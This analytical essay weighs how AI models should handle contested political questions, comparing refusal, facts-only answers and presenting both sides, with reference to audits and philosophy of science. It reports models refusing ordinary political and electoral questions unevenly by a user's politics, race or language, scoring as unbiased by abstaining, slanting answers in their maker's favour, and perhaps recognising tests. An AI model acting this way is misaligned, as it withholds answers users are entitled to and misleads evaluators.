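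Some base models look more like the last two cases than the first. One of the Llama base models appeared moderately left-wing after the instruction "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right-wing after "Please respond to the provided statement". Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it supported every policy when "Support" was the first option and opposed every policy when "Oppose" was. Averaging over both orders would have made it look perfectly centrist. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), whose tests also shuffle the answer options, makes the general point that a small distance from the centre mainly indicates a weak political signal.

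Correlation doesn't measure how strong a stance is. If a model's stance on every issue were a tenth as strong as the training text's, the correlation would be 1, yet the model would score very close to zero. Ceron and colleagues found only a weak signal in the base models.

Inconsistency is probably only part of the explanation, though. The three base models kept by Aldahoul and colleagues mostly gave the same answer whichever option came first, and their answers were a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative positions. Making those answers firmer would not turn them into a strong Democrat's answers, so some must have changed from conservative to liberal during post-training. Post-training therefore seems to add a lean as well as bring out an existing one. This fits the lopsided post-training data that Ceron and colleagues found in OLMo 3. The added lean need not reflect a company's politics.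 *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites research in which training larger models to be truthful strengthened their left-leaning tendencies.

The format of the survey questions also matters, because they force a choice. When Tam let the Llama models write freely, the tuned model produced balanced text on all 84 prompts, while the base model took sides. So although a raw model's answers are centrist on average, the single answer a user receives may be one-sided.

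### How far to trust the numbers

Ceron and colleagues' ratios depend on automatic labels. In a test on news articles, their method identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true skew could be larger. It also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as political, and such errors could distort the ratios in either direction. This error rate must be far lower on ordinary web pages, because the method labelled only about 6% of OLMo 3's main dataset as political. But more than nine-tenths of that dataset is neutral, so even a 2% error rate would account for almost a third of the documents labelled political.

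As another check, the researchers compared how many documents came from left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets, and the result pointed the same way. However, they classed 74 of the 94 outlets as left-leaning, which made that result likely from the start.

The correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each model contributes only eight issues, and Pythia's correlation was 0.66, which was not statistically significant. The four pre-training datasets are also so similar (their stances correlate at 0.96 on average) that a model's answers would probably correlate well with a dataset it wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues say they have shown an association, not a cause.

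All three comparisons use only a few open models, and no base model appears in more than one comparison. Of these models, only OLMo 3 has public data for both pre-training and post-training. None of the comparisons includes the base models behind ChatGPT or Claude. The direction of the skew in the training text seems fairly well supported, but its size does not.

### Balancing the text

To repair the raw model by balancing its training data, a developer would have to decide what ratio counts as balanced. A ratio of 1.66 to one is a skew only if one to one is right, and reasonable people would dispute that. The dividing line between left and right is also American. The instructions for labelling documents define the two sides by the views of Democrats and Republicans, and treat "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one. A researcher who used Danish voters'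 midpoint would get different ratios from the same text. Ceron and colleagues don't recommend equal balance, and they point out that giving every opinion an equal chance could extend to defences of Nazism.

They ask developers to document the composition of the training data instead, so that outsiders can trace a model's stances to their sources. This would make a raw model easier to defend than it is now, but a written rule would still have an advantage because critics can quote it and argue that it should change, as they can with a line in OpenAI's Model Spec. If they object to how a base model finished a sentence about abortion, they can learn at most that such sentences often end that way in the text one company chose to keep.

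## Refusing to answer

The shortest written rule is that the assistant declines any request that touches a contested matter. Nobody then has to work out how much space each side deserves or which position is in the middle.

### Refusal, deflection and reticence

The baseline proposed here is refusal. If a user asks "Should abortion be legal?" and the assistant replies "I can't help with that", it has refused, and the user gets nothing they asked for. If it suggests talking to a trusted friend, it has deflected, which has nearly the same effect on the user. An assistant that explains the law and the main arguments but withholds its own verdict is reticent, which is much milder than refusing.

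Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, also describe partial refusals, in which a model objects to a request and then partly fulfils it. They reserve the word "censorship" for refusals that suppress politically sensitive content, as opposed to those that prevent harm. In one example, Qwen 2.5 32B, a Chinese model, refuses a question that is sensitive in China but answers one that is sensitive in France. To tell the two kinds of refusal apart, they reduce a prompt to its topics and ask only whether the model can answer questions about them. They count a refusal of this reduced question as censorship, because the question asks for nothing harmful.

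Refusal rates depend heavily on the definition of refusal. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, counts every answer as a refusal unless the assistant presents some view as its own or as plainly correct. By this test, "I think both sides have real merit" takes a position, while "I don't have personal opinions, but here are the arguments" is a refusal, however long and useful the arguments are. So in many of the refusals Timoneda counts, the assistant discusses the question but doesn't endorse a view.

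### The case for silence

Conversations with AI systems can change people's minds. In the experiment by Potter and colleagues, models moved people towards Joe Biden even though nobody had told them to persuade. Timoneda cites other experiments in which AI conversations weakened belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% and changed people's preferences between candidates. An assistant with a political lean would push the same way in millions of private conversations, where the other campaign can't reply. A friend who argues for a candidate reaches only a few people, and someone else may be arguing the opposite to others.

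An assistant that says nothing about the candidates can't do this, even if its training has left it with a strong lean. The main advantage of refusal is that it works without anyone knowing the lean's size or direction, while every other baseline requires the developer to find the lean and correct it.

The argument for refusing is stronger during elections because there may be no time to correct a mistake. If an assistant misdescribes a candidate's record three days before the vote, many people will have voted before anyone notices. Google accepted this reasoning in 2024, when its Gemini chatbot declined to answer questions about elections and sent users to Google Search.

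An AI system can also treat users equally by never taking a position. Timoneda tested six AI systems on abortion with users of different political views. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, took no position in any of its 900 answers. The other five moved towards the user's side when they took a position.

### Drawing up the list

An assistant can avoid contested topics only if someone has decided which topics are contested. Abortion would be on almost any list, and the cause of global warming would be too if the list followed divisions between political parties. A strict rule would also cover a request to plan a week of family dinners, because people disagree about the ethics of eating animals. Any sensible developer would exempt meal planning, but a vegetarian could fairly ask why the assistant avoids other moral disputes but takes a side in this one by recommending chicken.

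Timoneda had to draw up a list of this kind to run the audit. He classed abortion and Catalan independence as contested, with a neutral range of 4 to 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. He classed climate change and Nazism as settled, with 10 as the right answer. Most people would accept these categories, but some details are open to dispute. An answer that Catalonia's future should be resolved within the Spanish constitution counts as leaning towards Spanish unity, although many Spaniards would call it neutral. To score 10 on climate change, a model has to say that humans are the main cause and that the threat is serious, and whether a threat is serious is partly a judgement about what matters.

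Models differ widely in which political topics they refuse to discuss. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models a short biography of a user, then questions from American, British and Australian election surveys. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, refused 72% of the questions about abortion but only 4.5% of those about Gaza and 2.5% of those about Ukraine. Llama 3.1 8B, an older Meta model, refused questions about Gaza most often, at 59%. It isn't clear that anyone at either company chose these priorities, but they affect users regardless.

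A defender of refusal can answer that the developer needn't write the list. Electoral authorities already publish the names of candidates and the text of ballot measures, and an assistant could decline to recommend a vote on any of them. This is a good answer because it takes most of the discretion away from the developer, but it also makes the rule much narrower. The assistant could still argue for a view on abortion wherever there was no referendum on it, so somebody would need to write a second rule for everything that isn't on a ballot.

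### Where to vote

Broader refusal rules block more plain information. A filter that stops every question about elections will stop "Where is my polling station?" and "When does registration close?" Both questions have correct answers that people accept regardless of their values. Someone who has voted at the same school for thirty years doesn't need to ask, but a first-time voter might miss the deadline without an answer.

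Referring people elsewhere reduces the damage done by refusing to answer. During the 2024 campaign, ChatGPT sent Americans who asked about voting procedures to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. This works for anyone who follows the link, but the assistant still avoids the question, and the approach depends on a good site existing.

A rule that allows factual questions about elections and refuses the rest requires someone to decide which questions are factual. "Has this candidate been convicted of a crime?" is factual, and the answer could decide how someone votes. "Would her tax plan cost me money?" sounds factual too, but economists may disagree about the answer. Refusing all election questions avoids these judgements, but it also stops the assistant from telling people where their polling station is.

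Developers have since moved away from broad refusals. OpenAI's Model Spec has a section headed "No topic is off limits", and developers' tests now tend to count refusals as a fault. In Timoneda's audit, GPT-5.5 declined to take a position in only 7% of its abortion answers. Consumer apps still tend not to recommend a candidate, but this limit is closer to the narrow rule about ballots than to the restrictions of 2024.

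### Who goes without an answer

When an assistant refuses to answer political questions, some users lose more than others. A user with newspaper subscriptions and politically active relatives can easily get the arguments elsewhere, but a user who has nobody to ask can't. Refusing also affects political causes unequally, in line with the general claim that inaction favours the stronger side. People who are content with a law can win without anyone hearing their case, but people who want to change it have to persuade others that something is wrong with it.

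The defender can reply to the first of these points that a slanted answer would most mislead a user with no other source, since nothing else would correct it. Refusing therefore protects such users if developers can't make the assistant discuss the subject fairly, but deprives them of something valuable if developers can.

The reply answers the second point less well. An assistant that won't discuss a proposed reform leaves the current law in place for everybody, including people who would have supported the reform if they had heard of it. A developer may find this acceptable, believing that reformers should win their arguments in public and not through software. That is a respectable but contestable view about how laws should change.

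### Who actually gets refused

Real assistants do not refuse everyone alike, contrary to what we have assumed so far. Timoneda's audit of 7,500 conversations tested for this. In each conversation, a scripted user chatted about a subject and, except in a comparison group, revealed a political view along the way. The user then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models judged whether each reply took a position and, if so, where it fell on the scale. The results for abortion were as follows.

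| System | Replies with no position, all users | Replies with a position, strongly liberal users | Replies with a position, strongly conservative users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 90% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 5% | 35% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 26% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 31% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Claude took a position with strongly conservative users seven times as often as with strongly liberal ones, though it didn't always agree with the conservatives. GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral answered liberals more often. On Catalan independence, Grok took a position in 56% of its replies to strong supporters of Spanish unity but only 5% of its replies to strong supporters of independence. A user who gets a polite "I don't take sides" can't tell from the conversation that someone with other politics got an answer.

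Refusals also occur on factual questions. Gemma took a position on climate change in at least 96% of its replies to users who were undecided or accepted the science, but in 52% and 58% of its replies to the two groups of sceptical users. When it did answer sceptics, it mostly followed the scientific consensus.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also found uneven refusals when they gave models biographies stating the user's ideology. Most of the open models refused less than 1% of the time, but Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5% of requests from conservative users, 7.0% from neutral users and 3.1% from liberal users. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused conservatives 25.5% of the time, liberals 16.2% and neutral users 11.9%, so stating either ideology made this model more likely to refuse. Refusal rates also varied by race in some models. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43% of requests from users described as Indigenous,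 compared with 25% to 31% for every other group.

Claude answered conservatives more readily in one audit and refused them more often in the other, but the audits tested different Claude models and made different requests. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked for a rating on a five-point scale, while Timoneda's users asked for an opinion at the end of a chat. Neither result supports a general claim that Claude favours or disfavours conservatives. Together they suggest that a company's stated policy doesn't determine who gets refused, and that the pattern can reverse between two of its models.

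Whether a model refuses also depends partly on chance. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of requests at the first attempt. After the researchers resubmitted the failures up to five times, 12% of all requests still had no usable answer, so a user who repeats a refused request will sometimes get an answer.

The subject of a request can matter as much as the person making it. Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reports that a study by the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its content decisions, found leading chatbots far more willing to criticise democratic leaders than authoritarian ones. Language can have a similar effect. Timoneda cites research by Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and only 19% in English. Russian speakers, many of whom live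 under Putin's government, were the least likely to get an answer about him.

These differences weaken the claim that refusing is the simple option. To refuse evenly, a developer has to test for unevenness across users, subjects and languages, which is much the same work as checking answers for bias. The differences don't refute a rule of refusing, though, since a developer could in principle correct all of them.

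### Scoring a refusal as a centrist answer

An auditor who scores a model's politics with a single number has to decide how to handle refusals. One method leaves them out. Another scores each refusal at the midpoint of the scale, on the theory that a user who hears no verdict gets a balanced impression. Timoneda calculated the results both ways, and they differed greatly.

On the abortion scale, 0 means that abortion should be illegal in all cases and 10 that it should be legal in all cases. The scripted users had five identities, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The effect is how many points a model's answer moves towards legality with each step towards the liberal end. For DeepSeek, it was 1.53 when Timoneda counted only the answers that took a position, or about six points over all four steps. With refusals scored at 5, the effect fell to 0.36, or about one and a half points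 in total.

DeepSeek's effect dropped because it took a position in only about a quarter of its replies. The other three quarters were refusals filled in as fives, which don't vary with the user. A quarter of 1.53 is 0.38, close to the figure Timoneda found. Claude's effect fell from 0.30 to 0.02 in the same way. GPT rarely refused, so its effect only fell from 0.79 to 0.70.

Both figures are correct. The lower one describes the average reply, including refusals, while the higher one describes only the replies in which DeepSeek answered. Those answers averaged 0.09, close to a total ban, for strongly conservative users and 8.21 for strongly liberal users. The higher figure rests on only 178 answers, and the users who got an answer may not be typical. Still, an auditor who reported only the lower figure would make DeepSeek look far steadier than it is.

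Scoring a refusal at the midpoint is also questionable. In a pilot with an earlier GPT model, Timoneda scored 700 answers by hand. The two judging models excluded 555 of them, nearly all as refusals. Timoneda had given 347 of these a 5, the midpoint, and had placed all of the other 208 slightly towards legality. One person's scores for one model aren't conclusive, but they suggest that an answer can favour one side even when it declines to take one.

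A model can also take sides before it refuses. Scripted users summed up their views to DeepSeek just before asking the question, and its replies to those summaries averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. It had already partly agreed with each group before it declined to answer.

Manduru and Domeniconi (2025), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, have a name for the general problem. Vacuous neutrality is a low bias score that a model earns through some failing, such as guessing at random or abstaining indiscriminately, instead of through sound reasoning. They tested nine small models on questions about social stereotypes. Some of these questions leave out the information needed to answer them, for example by mentioning an old man and a young man and then asking which of them was forgetful. The right answer is "unknown". For such questions the bias score is

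bias score = (1 − accuracy) × stereotyping,

where stereotyping measures how far the model's guesses follow the stereotype. A model that always replies "unknown" has an accuracy of 1 here, so its bias score is zero. It would give the same useless reply to a question whose text plainly identifies the forgetful man. All nine models had bias scores within about 15 percentage points of zero, yet their competence varied widely. These were small models and the questions weren't about politics, but the lesson carries over to political audits. An assistant can get a perfect score for balance by never answering.

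### Refusing in the app but not in the model

A company can make its product refuse a question without changing how the underlying model would answer it. It might put a standing instruction before each conversation, or use a separate filter to block certain requests. In October 2026 Convovo, a commercial studio, reported a test that compared consumer apps with the models behind them. The apps declined to name a candidate, but the same companies' models, accessed through the developer interface, picked one party in over 90% of races.

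This result needs independent replication because it comes from a commercial studio, which gains publicity from striking findings. The 90% figure also measures how consistently the models chose rather than how strongly they leaned. A model with only a slight lean would pick the same party every time if the software always took its more likely answer.

Even so, the test supports both sides of the argument about refusal. Defenders can say the rule worked, because people who used the apps got no recommendation from a model that would have favoured one party. Critics can say the preference remains and may influence answers the rule doesn't cover, such as a summary of a candidate's record. The two audits also reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through developer interfaces, so refusal rates in the companies' own apps may differ. A newspaper that built an election guide on one of the models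 in Convovo's test could get the preference without the refusal, unless it wrote its own rule.

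## Stating facts and leaving values to the user

A refusal withholds facts as well as opinions, but many people who distrust an assistant's opinions accept its facts. They propose that the assistant state facts and never say what ought to be done. If a user asked whether abortion should be legal, the assistant would describe the law where the user lives, the medical risks at each stage of pregnancy and the results of opinion polls, but it would not say whether the law is good. It could report that most people in a country hold a particular moral view, because that is a fact about those people whether or not the view is right.

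This rule handles the climate request better than refusal does. Human activity caused most of the recent warming, so the assistant says so, even to a user whose party disputes it, and doesn't give doubters equal space.

### The case for facts alone

The proposal relies on a gap between facts and values that the Scottish philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century. Writers on morality, he noticed, kept moving from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how they got there. Philosophers usually conclude that, as Heather Douglas puts it in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (2007), "one cannot derive an ought from an is". For example, even if a new law would save public money, whether parliament should pass it depends on whether the saving matters more than whatever the law would sacrifice. Under a facts-only rule, the user makes that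 judgment.

In the early twentieth century the German sociologist Max Weber made a professional rule out of this gap. He argued that a scholar can tell people which means would achieve an aim and what those means would cost, but has no special authority to choose the aim. The modern version of his rule is the value-free ideal. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, states it as the principle that nobody should justify scientific findings by appeal to non-epistemic values, such as moral or political ones. (Epistemic values, such as accuracy, belong to inquiry itself and are welcome.)

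Betz derives the ideal from democracy and personal autonomy. If experts' values shape the findings that guide policy, a few experts end up choosing society's goals, and individuals who rely on such findings lose some control over their own decisions. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*, adds the truth of scientific knowledge and public trust in science to the traditional reasons. The democratic argument seems to apply even more strongly to an AI company, because nobody elected it.

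However, a baseline has to cover more than this ideal does. Betz applies the ideal to how scientists justify a finding, and he allows values to influence which questions they study. An assistant must also choose which facts to give, phrase them, and decide when it is sure enough to state them. Many of its users also want something other than facts.

### Choosing which facts to state

In countries with good medical care, a legal abortion early in pregnancy carries a lower risk of death for the woman than childbirth. Ultrasound can usually detect cardiac activity in the embryo from about the sixth week. Both statements are true, and neither is about what anyone ought to do. But a reader who sees only the first will probably form a different impression of abortion from one who sees only the second.

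Telling the assistant to state every relevant fact doesn't help much, because relevance depends on values. Cardiac activity matters a great deal to someone who thinks any developing human life deserves protection, and much less to someone who thinks moral standing begins with consciousness. An answer with every fact that matters to anyone would be too long to read, and the assistant would still have to choose which fact to put first.

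An assistant's choice of facts can also serve the company that built it. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) gathered 206 unflattering news stories about seven AI companies and had three models from each company discuss them. The 25 prompts ranged from simply asking for a summary to asking whether a subscriber should boycott the company. Judge models scored each reply from 1 to 5 for tone, content and completeness, and the average measured how favourable the reply was to the company. A 5 for completeness meant that the reply left out information that reflected badly on the company.

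Raw averages would be misleading because some companies have worse scandals than others and some models are more favourable to every company, so the analysis corrects for both. Suppose other companies' models average 2.5 on a story about xAI, which makes the Grok models, and Grok is usually 0.2 points more favourable about companies other than xAI. Grok should then score about 2.7 on the xAI story, and anything above that counts as partiality. A partiality of 1 would mean that a company's models were as favourable as possible about their own maker and as unfavourable as possible about every other company. xAI's models came out at 0.148, DeepSeek's at 0.082, Anthropic's at 0.047 and OpenAI's at 0.036. The models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear partiality.

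xAI's figure amounts to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and OpenAI's to about 0.14. A user who reads one reply has no way of noticing a difference that small, and Finke and Casper needed thousands of replies to detect it. The newest model from each of the four companies was also its least partial (or tied for least). That may be real progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

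These figures don't isolate omission, since they mix it with tone and verdicts on questions such as the boycott. When a prompt asked whether a story was accurate, doubt also counted as favourable to the company, although a model might sometimes have better grounds for doubting a story about its own maker. The study also doesn't show why the effect arises. A company may have trained its models to protect its reputation, or the training text may simply contain a lot of what its employees wrote. In the second case the company would have neutrality of aim, but its users would get the same slant.

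### Words that describe and judge

An assistant that has picked its facts fairly still has to put them into words. The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1985) used the term "thick concepts" for ideas that both describe and judge, such as cruelty. Calling a prison guard cruel conveys something about what he did and condemns him for it. A defender of the facts-only rule would replace the word with a plain description, such as that the guard kept a prisoner awake for three nights. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (2002) argued that we can't always separate the description from the judgment, because someone who doesn't understand why cruelty is bad wouldn't know which other acts to call cruel. Betz mentions this objection but leaves it open, since he is defending the ideal against a different objection.

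A plain description usually works well enough for a single act, but less well in a summary. A historian who describes a dictatorship's prisons in three sentences can't list every act, and a summary without words like "cruel" may leave readers thinking the prisons were ordinary.

When an assistant states facts about abortion, even its choice of noun is contestable. "Unborn child" describes a stage of development but also suggests a child's claims on other people. "Fetus" is the medical term and sounds neutral to many readers, but opponents of abortion often hear a clinical word that hides a human being. An assistant could copy the user's word, but then people on each side would read facts in their own side's language. It could also write only about "ending a pregnancy", but that phrase leaves out the fetus, which suits one side better than the other. "Fetus" is probably the easiest to defend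 because doctors on both sides use it, but using it is still a contestable stance.

Wording can affect decisions even when no single word carries a judgement. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group read these options:

- Programme A will save 200 people.
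- Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

Of this group, 72% chose A. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths:

- Under programme C, 400 people will die.
- Under programme D, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

A and C are the same programme, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths. B and D are also the same. But only 22% of the second group chose C, so the change of wording cut support for the certain option by 50 percentage points. Some critics say readers may take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two descriptions don't quite match.

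An assistant that reports on such a programme has to mention survivors, deaths or both. Mentioning both is a good remedy here because there are only two descriptions to give. Most subjects allow many more. An assistant can describe a tax cut in pounds, as a share of income, by who gains most or by what the government will no longer be able to buy.

### How sure is sure enough

People seldom know facts with certainty, so an assistant that reports only facts needs a rule for when a claim is likely enough to state. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that no such rule can be free of values. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept one. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Scientists should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of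 a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual cut-offs for a significant result.

Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one inductive risk. Rudner gives no formula for managing it, but one follows from the standard rule of choosing the action with the best expected result. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, c_f the cost of asserting it if it is false, and c_w the cost of withholding it if it is true. Asserting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_f, and withholding it has an expected cost of p × c_w. Asserting is therefore better when (1 − p) × c_f is less than p × c_w, which rearranges to

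p > c_f / (c_f + c_w).

If asserting a false claim is nine times as bad as withholding a true one, the probability threshold for asserting a claim is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5.

Suppose an assistant's evidence makes it 70% likely that a candidate took a bribe. Someone who thinks falsely accusing a candidate is nine times as bad as failing to tell voters about a real bribe would want the assistant to say nothing. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad would want it to report the bribe. They agree about the evidence but disagree about how bad each mistake is, so the assistant takes a contestable stance whether it reports the bribe or stays silent. The climate question causes so little trouble because, under the same formula, a claim that is 99.9% likely clears the threshold even for someone who thinks a false assertion is 900 times as bad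 as a missed truth.

The threshold can also vary by subject. In *Corporate Loyalty*, a keyword search suggested that Anthropic's models expressed doubt that a story was genuine in 22% of replies about Anthropic and 9% of replies about other companies. Finke and Casper found that adjusting for whether a story was newer than a model's training text barely changed the overall results. The figures are rough, but one would expect this gap if the models required stronger evidence for bad news about their maker.

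### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that tests suggest is free of active virus. The evidence may be strong enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but too weak for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, one verdict has to serve both. Always applying the strictest threshold would deny the vet a vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the vet and the doctor can each apply their own threshold.

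This argument applies strongly to an assistant, which has far more kinds of user than Jeffrey's scientist. A 95% chance that a mushroom in a photograph is edible is high enough for answering a quiz question but far too low for someone who plans to eat it. Jeffrey allowed one alternative, in which the scientist decides separately for each use. An assistant can do this by asking what the mushroom is for, but it then has to weigh the consequences of a mistake itself.

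Three years earlier, Rudner had answered the idea that scientists could report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 70% has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 70%, and must have judged the evidence for it good enough. Jeffrey replied that it isn't a scientist's job to accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He admitted that Rudner's point was one of the most serious difficulties for his own view and might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his account doesn't resemble science as people ordinarily think of it, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations without giving a probability that they are true.

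Jeffrey's answer suits a person who merely has a degree of belief better than it suits an assistant that has to publish one, since an assistant that writes "70%" has chosen to write that instead of 60%. Still, the choice between 60% and 70% usually matters less than the choice between guilty and innocent. Rudner's argument shows that some value judgement always remains, but not that it is a large one. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* similarly concludes that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where the choice of method adds little further uncertainty and where people are unlikely to manipulate or misunderstand the stated uncertainty. A weather forecast probably meets those conditions, but a 30% chance that a named politician took bribes probably doesn't, because opponents would quote it as an accusation.

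Douglas extends Rudner's argument to the stage at which scientists describe their data. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and after two years examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of experts looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Counting doubtful slides as cancerous risks needless regulation, while counting them as healthy risks leaving people exposed. One industry-sponsored re-examination helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine. So the data used to calculate a probability may already reflect someone's view of which mistake is worse.

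Douglas argues that values may help decide how much evidence a claim needs but may never replace the evidence, so wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is.

Betz thinks that careful wording can avoid the problem. When experts disagree about the slides, they can report the range of tumour counts instead of picking one. They can say that an outcome is possible, or that a result follows if one accepts a certain rate of error. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors similar guidance, which distinguishes six states of knowledge, from barely understanding a process to having a full probability distribution for it, and sets out what sort of statement each state supports. Betz recommends weakening a claim until it is as certain as the claim that coal burns. The chance of error is then too small to matter in practice, so nobody has to weigh the consequences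 of error.

This seems right about error, at least for scientists with time to spell out what they don't know. But hedging makes it harder to choose which facts to state. One of Betz's model phrases is "We have not been able to refute, that…". An assistant could truthfully use it to raise the possibility that almost any candidate took a bribe, provided nobody had investigated. Betz's method ensures that such statements are true, but it can't determine which true statements to make. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also argues that advisers cannot avoid value judgements, for pragmatic reasons including the form in which they must communicate their results.

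### Requests for a judgement or a plan

Hume's gap is also a problem for a facts-only assistant. If facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do, then an assistant asked to plan a week of dinners could list the price of salmon and the protein in lentils, but it couldn't choose the meals from those facts alone.

The assistant could make its advice conditional, as in "If cost matters most, have lentils on Tuesday." Betz recommends this for scientific advice and points out that Douglas does too. The adviser commits only to the link between the aim and the means, and Weber gave scholars the task of working out such links. Conditional advice works well when the user has stated an aim. Answering a request for the cheapest week of vegetarian dinners is almost a calculation. But if the user hasn't mentioned meat, alcohol, allergies, budget or cooking time, and each of these has just two settings,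 there are 32 combinations, which is more plans than a user would want. The assistant has to guess some of the settings or ask about them, and choosing which ones to ask about involves values, as it did in the original example.

Some requests can't be met with a conditional answer. A person who asks which of two opening paragraphs is better wants a judgement, not word counts. Finke and Casper included several such prompts. In one, a user who works at the company in the news story asks whether the story supports the case for leaving and wants a single answer. The models nearly always answered. The few refusals all came from Anthropic's models. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 declined to say whether to boycott Anthropic because it had "an obvious conflict of interest". A strict facts-only assistant would have had to decline every such request, whichever company it concerned.

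A defender could limit the rule to political and moral controversies and let the assistant judge paragraphs and plan dinners freely. That version is much more sensible, but it needs a list of controversies, so it has the same difficulty as a rule of refusal.

### Keeping fact and value apart

Even so, the distinction between fact and value is still useful to an assistant that can't follow it completely. Without it, we would have little basis for criticizing an assistant that plays down its maker's scandals. Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, defends the value-free ideal on similar grounds. He argues that if scientists may use moral or political values to justify their hypotheses, critics must also accept practices they now condemn, such as bias towards whoever funded the research. Douglas would answer that her ban on using values in place of evidence already rules this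 out. The ban covers a scientist who ignores an unwelcome result, but it is less clear whether it covers a sponsor who sincerely believes overregulation is the worse mistake and so asks for stronger evidence of harm.

Recent defenders also treat the ideal as something to approximate. *Inductive risk* defines it as the aim of avoiding significant non-epistemic value judgements "as much as possible", and Stamenkovic would minimise the influence of such values instead of excluding them. An assistant can adopt the same aim. Asked about abortion, it can give the same account of the medical risks whatever the user's politics, and say where the factual questions end and the dispute about moral standing begins. When it has to make a judgement, it can say what that judgement depends on. In Finke and Casper's study, two of the Claude models sometimes reminded users that Anthropic had made them and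 that users should therefore discount their views. An assistant planning dinner can state its assumptions in one line: "I've assumed that you eat meat and want to keep costs down."

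## Presenting both sides

An assistant that states only facts about abortion can't address the points on which people disagree. A common solution is to let it also present the arguments on each side without endorsing any. Newspapers and broadcasters have long done this, so most users are already familiar with the format.

### Hedging, reporting views and reporting uncertainty

A both-sides answer reports views that people hold. On abortion, it might explain that many opponents think a fetus has the same right to life as a newborn baby, and that many supporters think no state may force a woman to continue a pregnancy. Such a report can be wrong, for example if few opponents hold the view it attributes to them. The reply "Abortion is a complex issue, and people feel strongly about it" is a hedge that sounds balanced. It commits to nothing that a discovery could prove wrong, and the user learns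 nothing from it.

Uncertainty depends on the evidence. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by between 2.5 and 4 °C. The width of that range reflects how much scientists have yet to find out, and political agreement would not narrow it.

Confusing these kinds of answer misleads people. Asked about the recent warming, an assistant can truthfully report that some politicians dispute the human role, but it would be false to add that the main cause remains uncertain. With abortion the mistake tends to run the other way. "We don't yet know whether a fetus has rights" suggests that a laboratory might find out. (Researchers do disagree about when a fetus can first feel pain, and an assistant should report that as uncertainty.)

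A model can give balanced answers and still lean towards one side. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), models gave balanced answers to questions without a consensus, but took definite positions when they acted as judges. Some favoured vegetarianism for health and environmental reasons. A rule that models must present both sides when answering direct questions therefore wouldn't stop them from favouring one side when a user asks which of two essays on abortion is better.

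### Mill's case for hearing opponents

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for presenting both sides. He argued that people who suppress a true opinion lose the chance to correct their own mistake, while those who suppress a false one forget the reasons for the truth and come to hold it as a prejudice. Most often, he thought, each side has part of the truth. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he wrote, because someone who can't answer the opposing reasons has no good ground for preferring his own.

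Mill argued that a student should hear opponents' arguments from people who believe them and defend them as well as they can, because a student who gets them from his own teachers, along with the refutations, has not properly encountered them. Few people have a friend who could present both sides of the abortion debate this way, but an assistant can partly do so by drawing on what committed advocates have written, at a length and level that suit the user.

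Presenting both sides serves users much better than a refusal, and it is useful even to those who have made up their minds. Mill would have thought these users most need to hear the other side, but they may not get to. According to *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, models cover fewer views once a user has revealed a belief.

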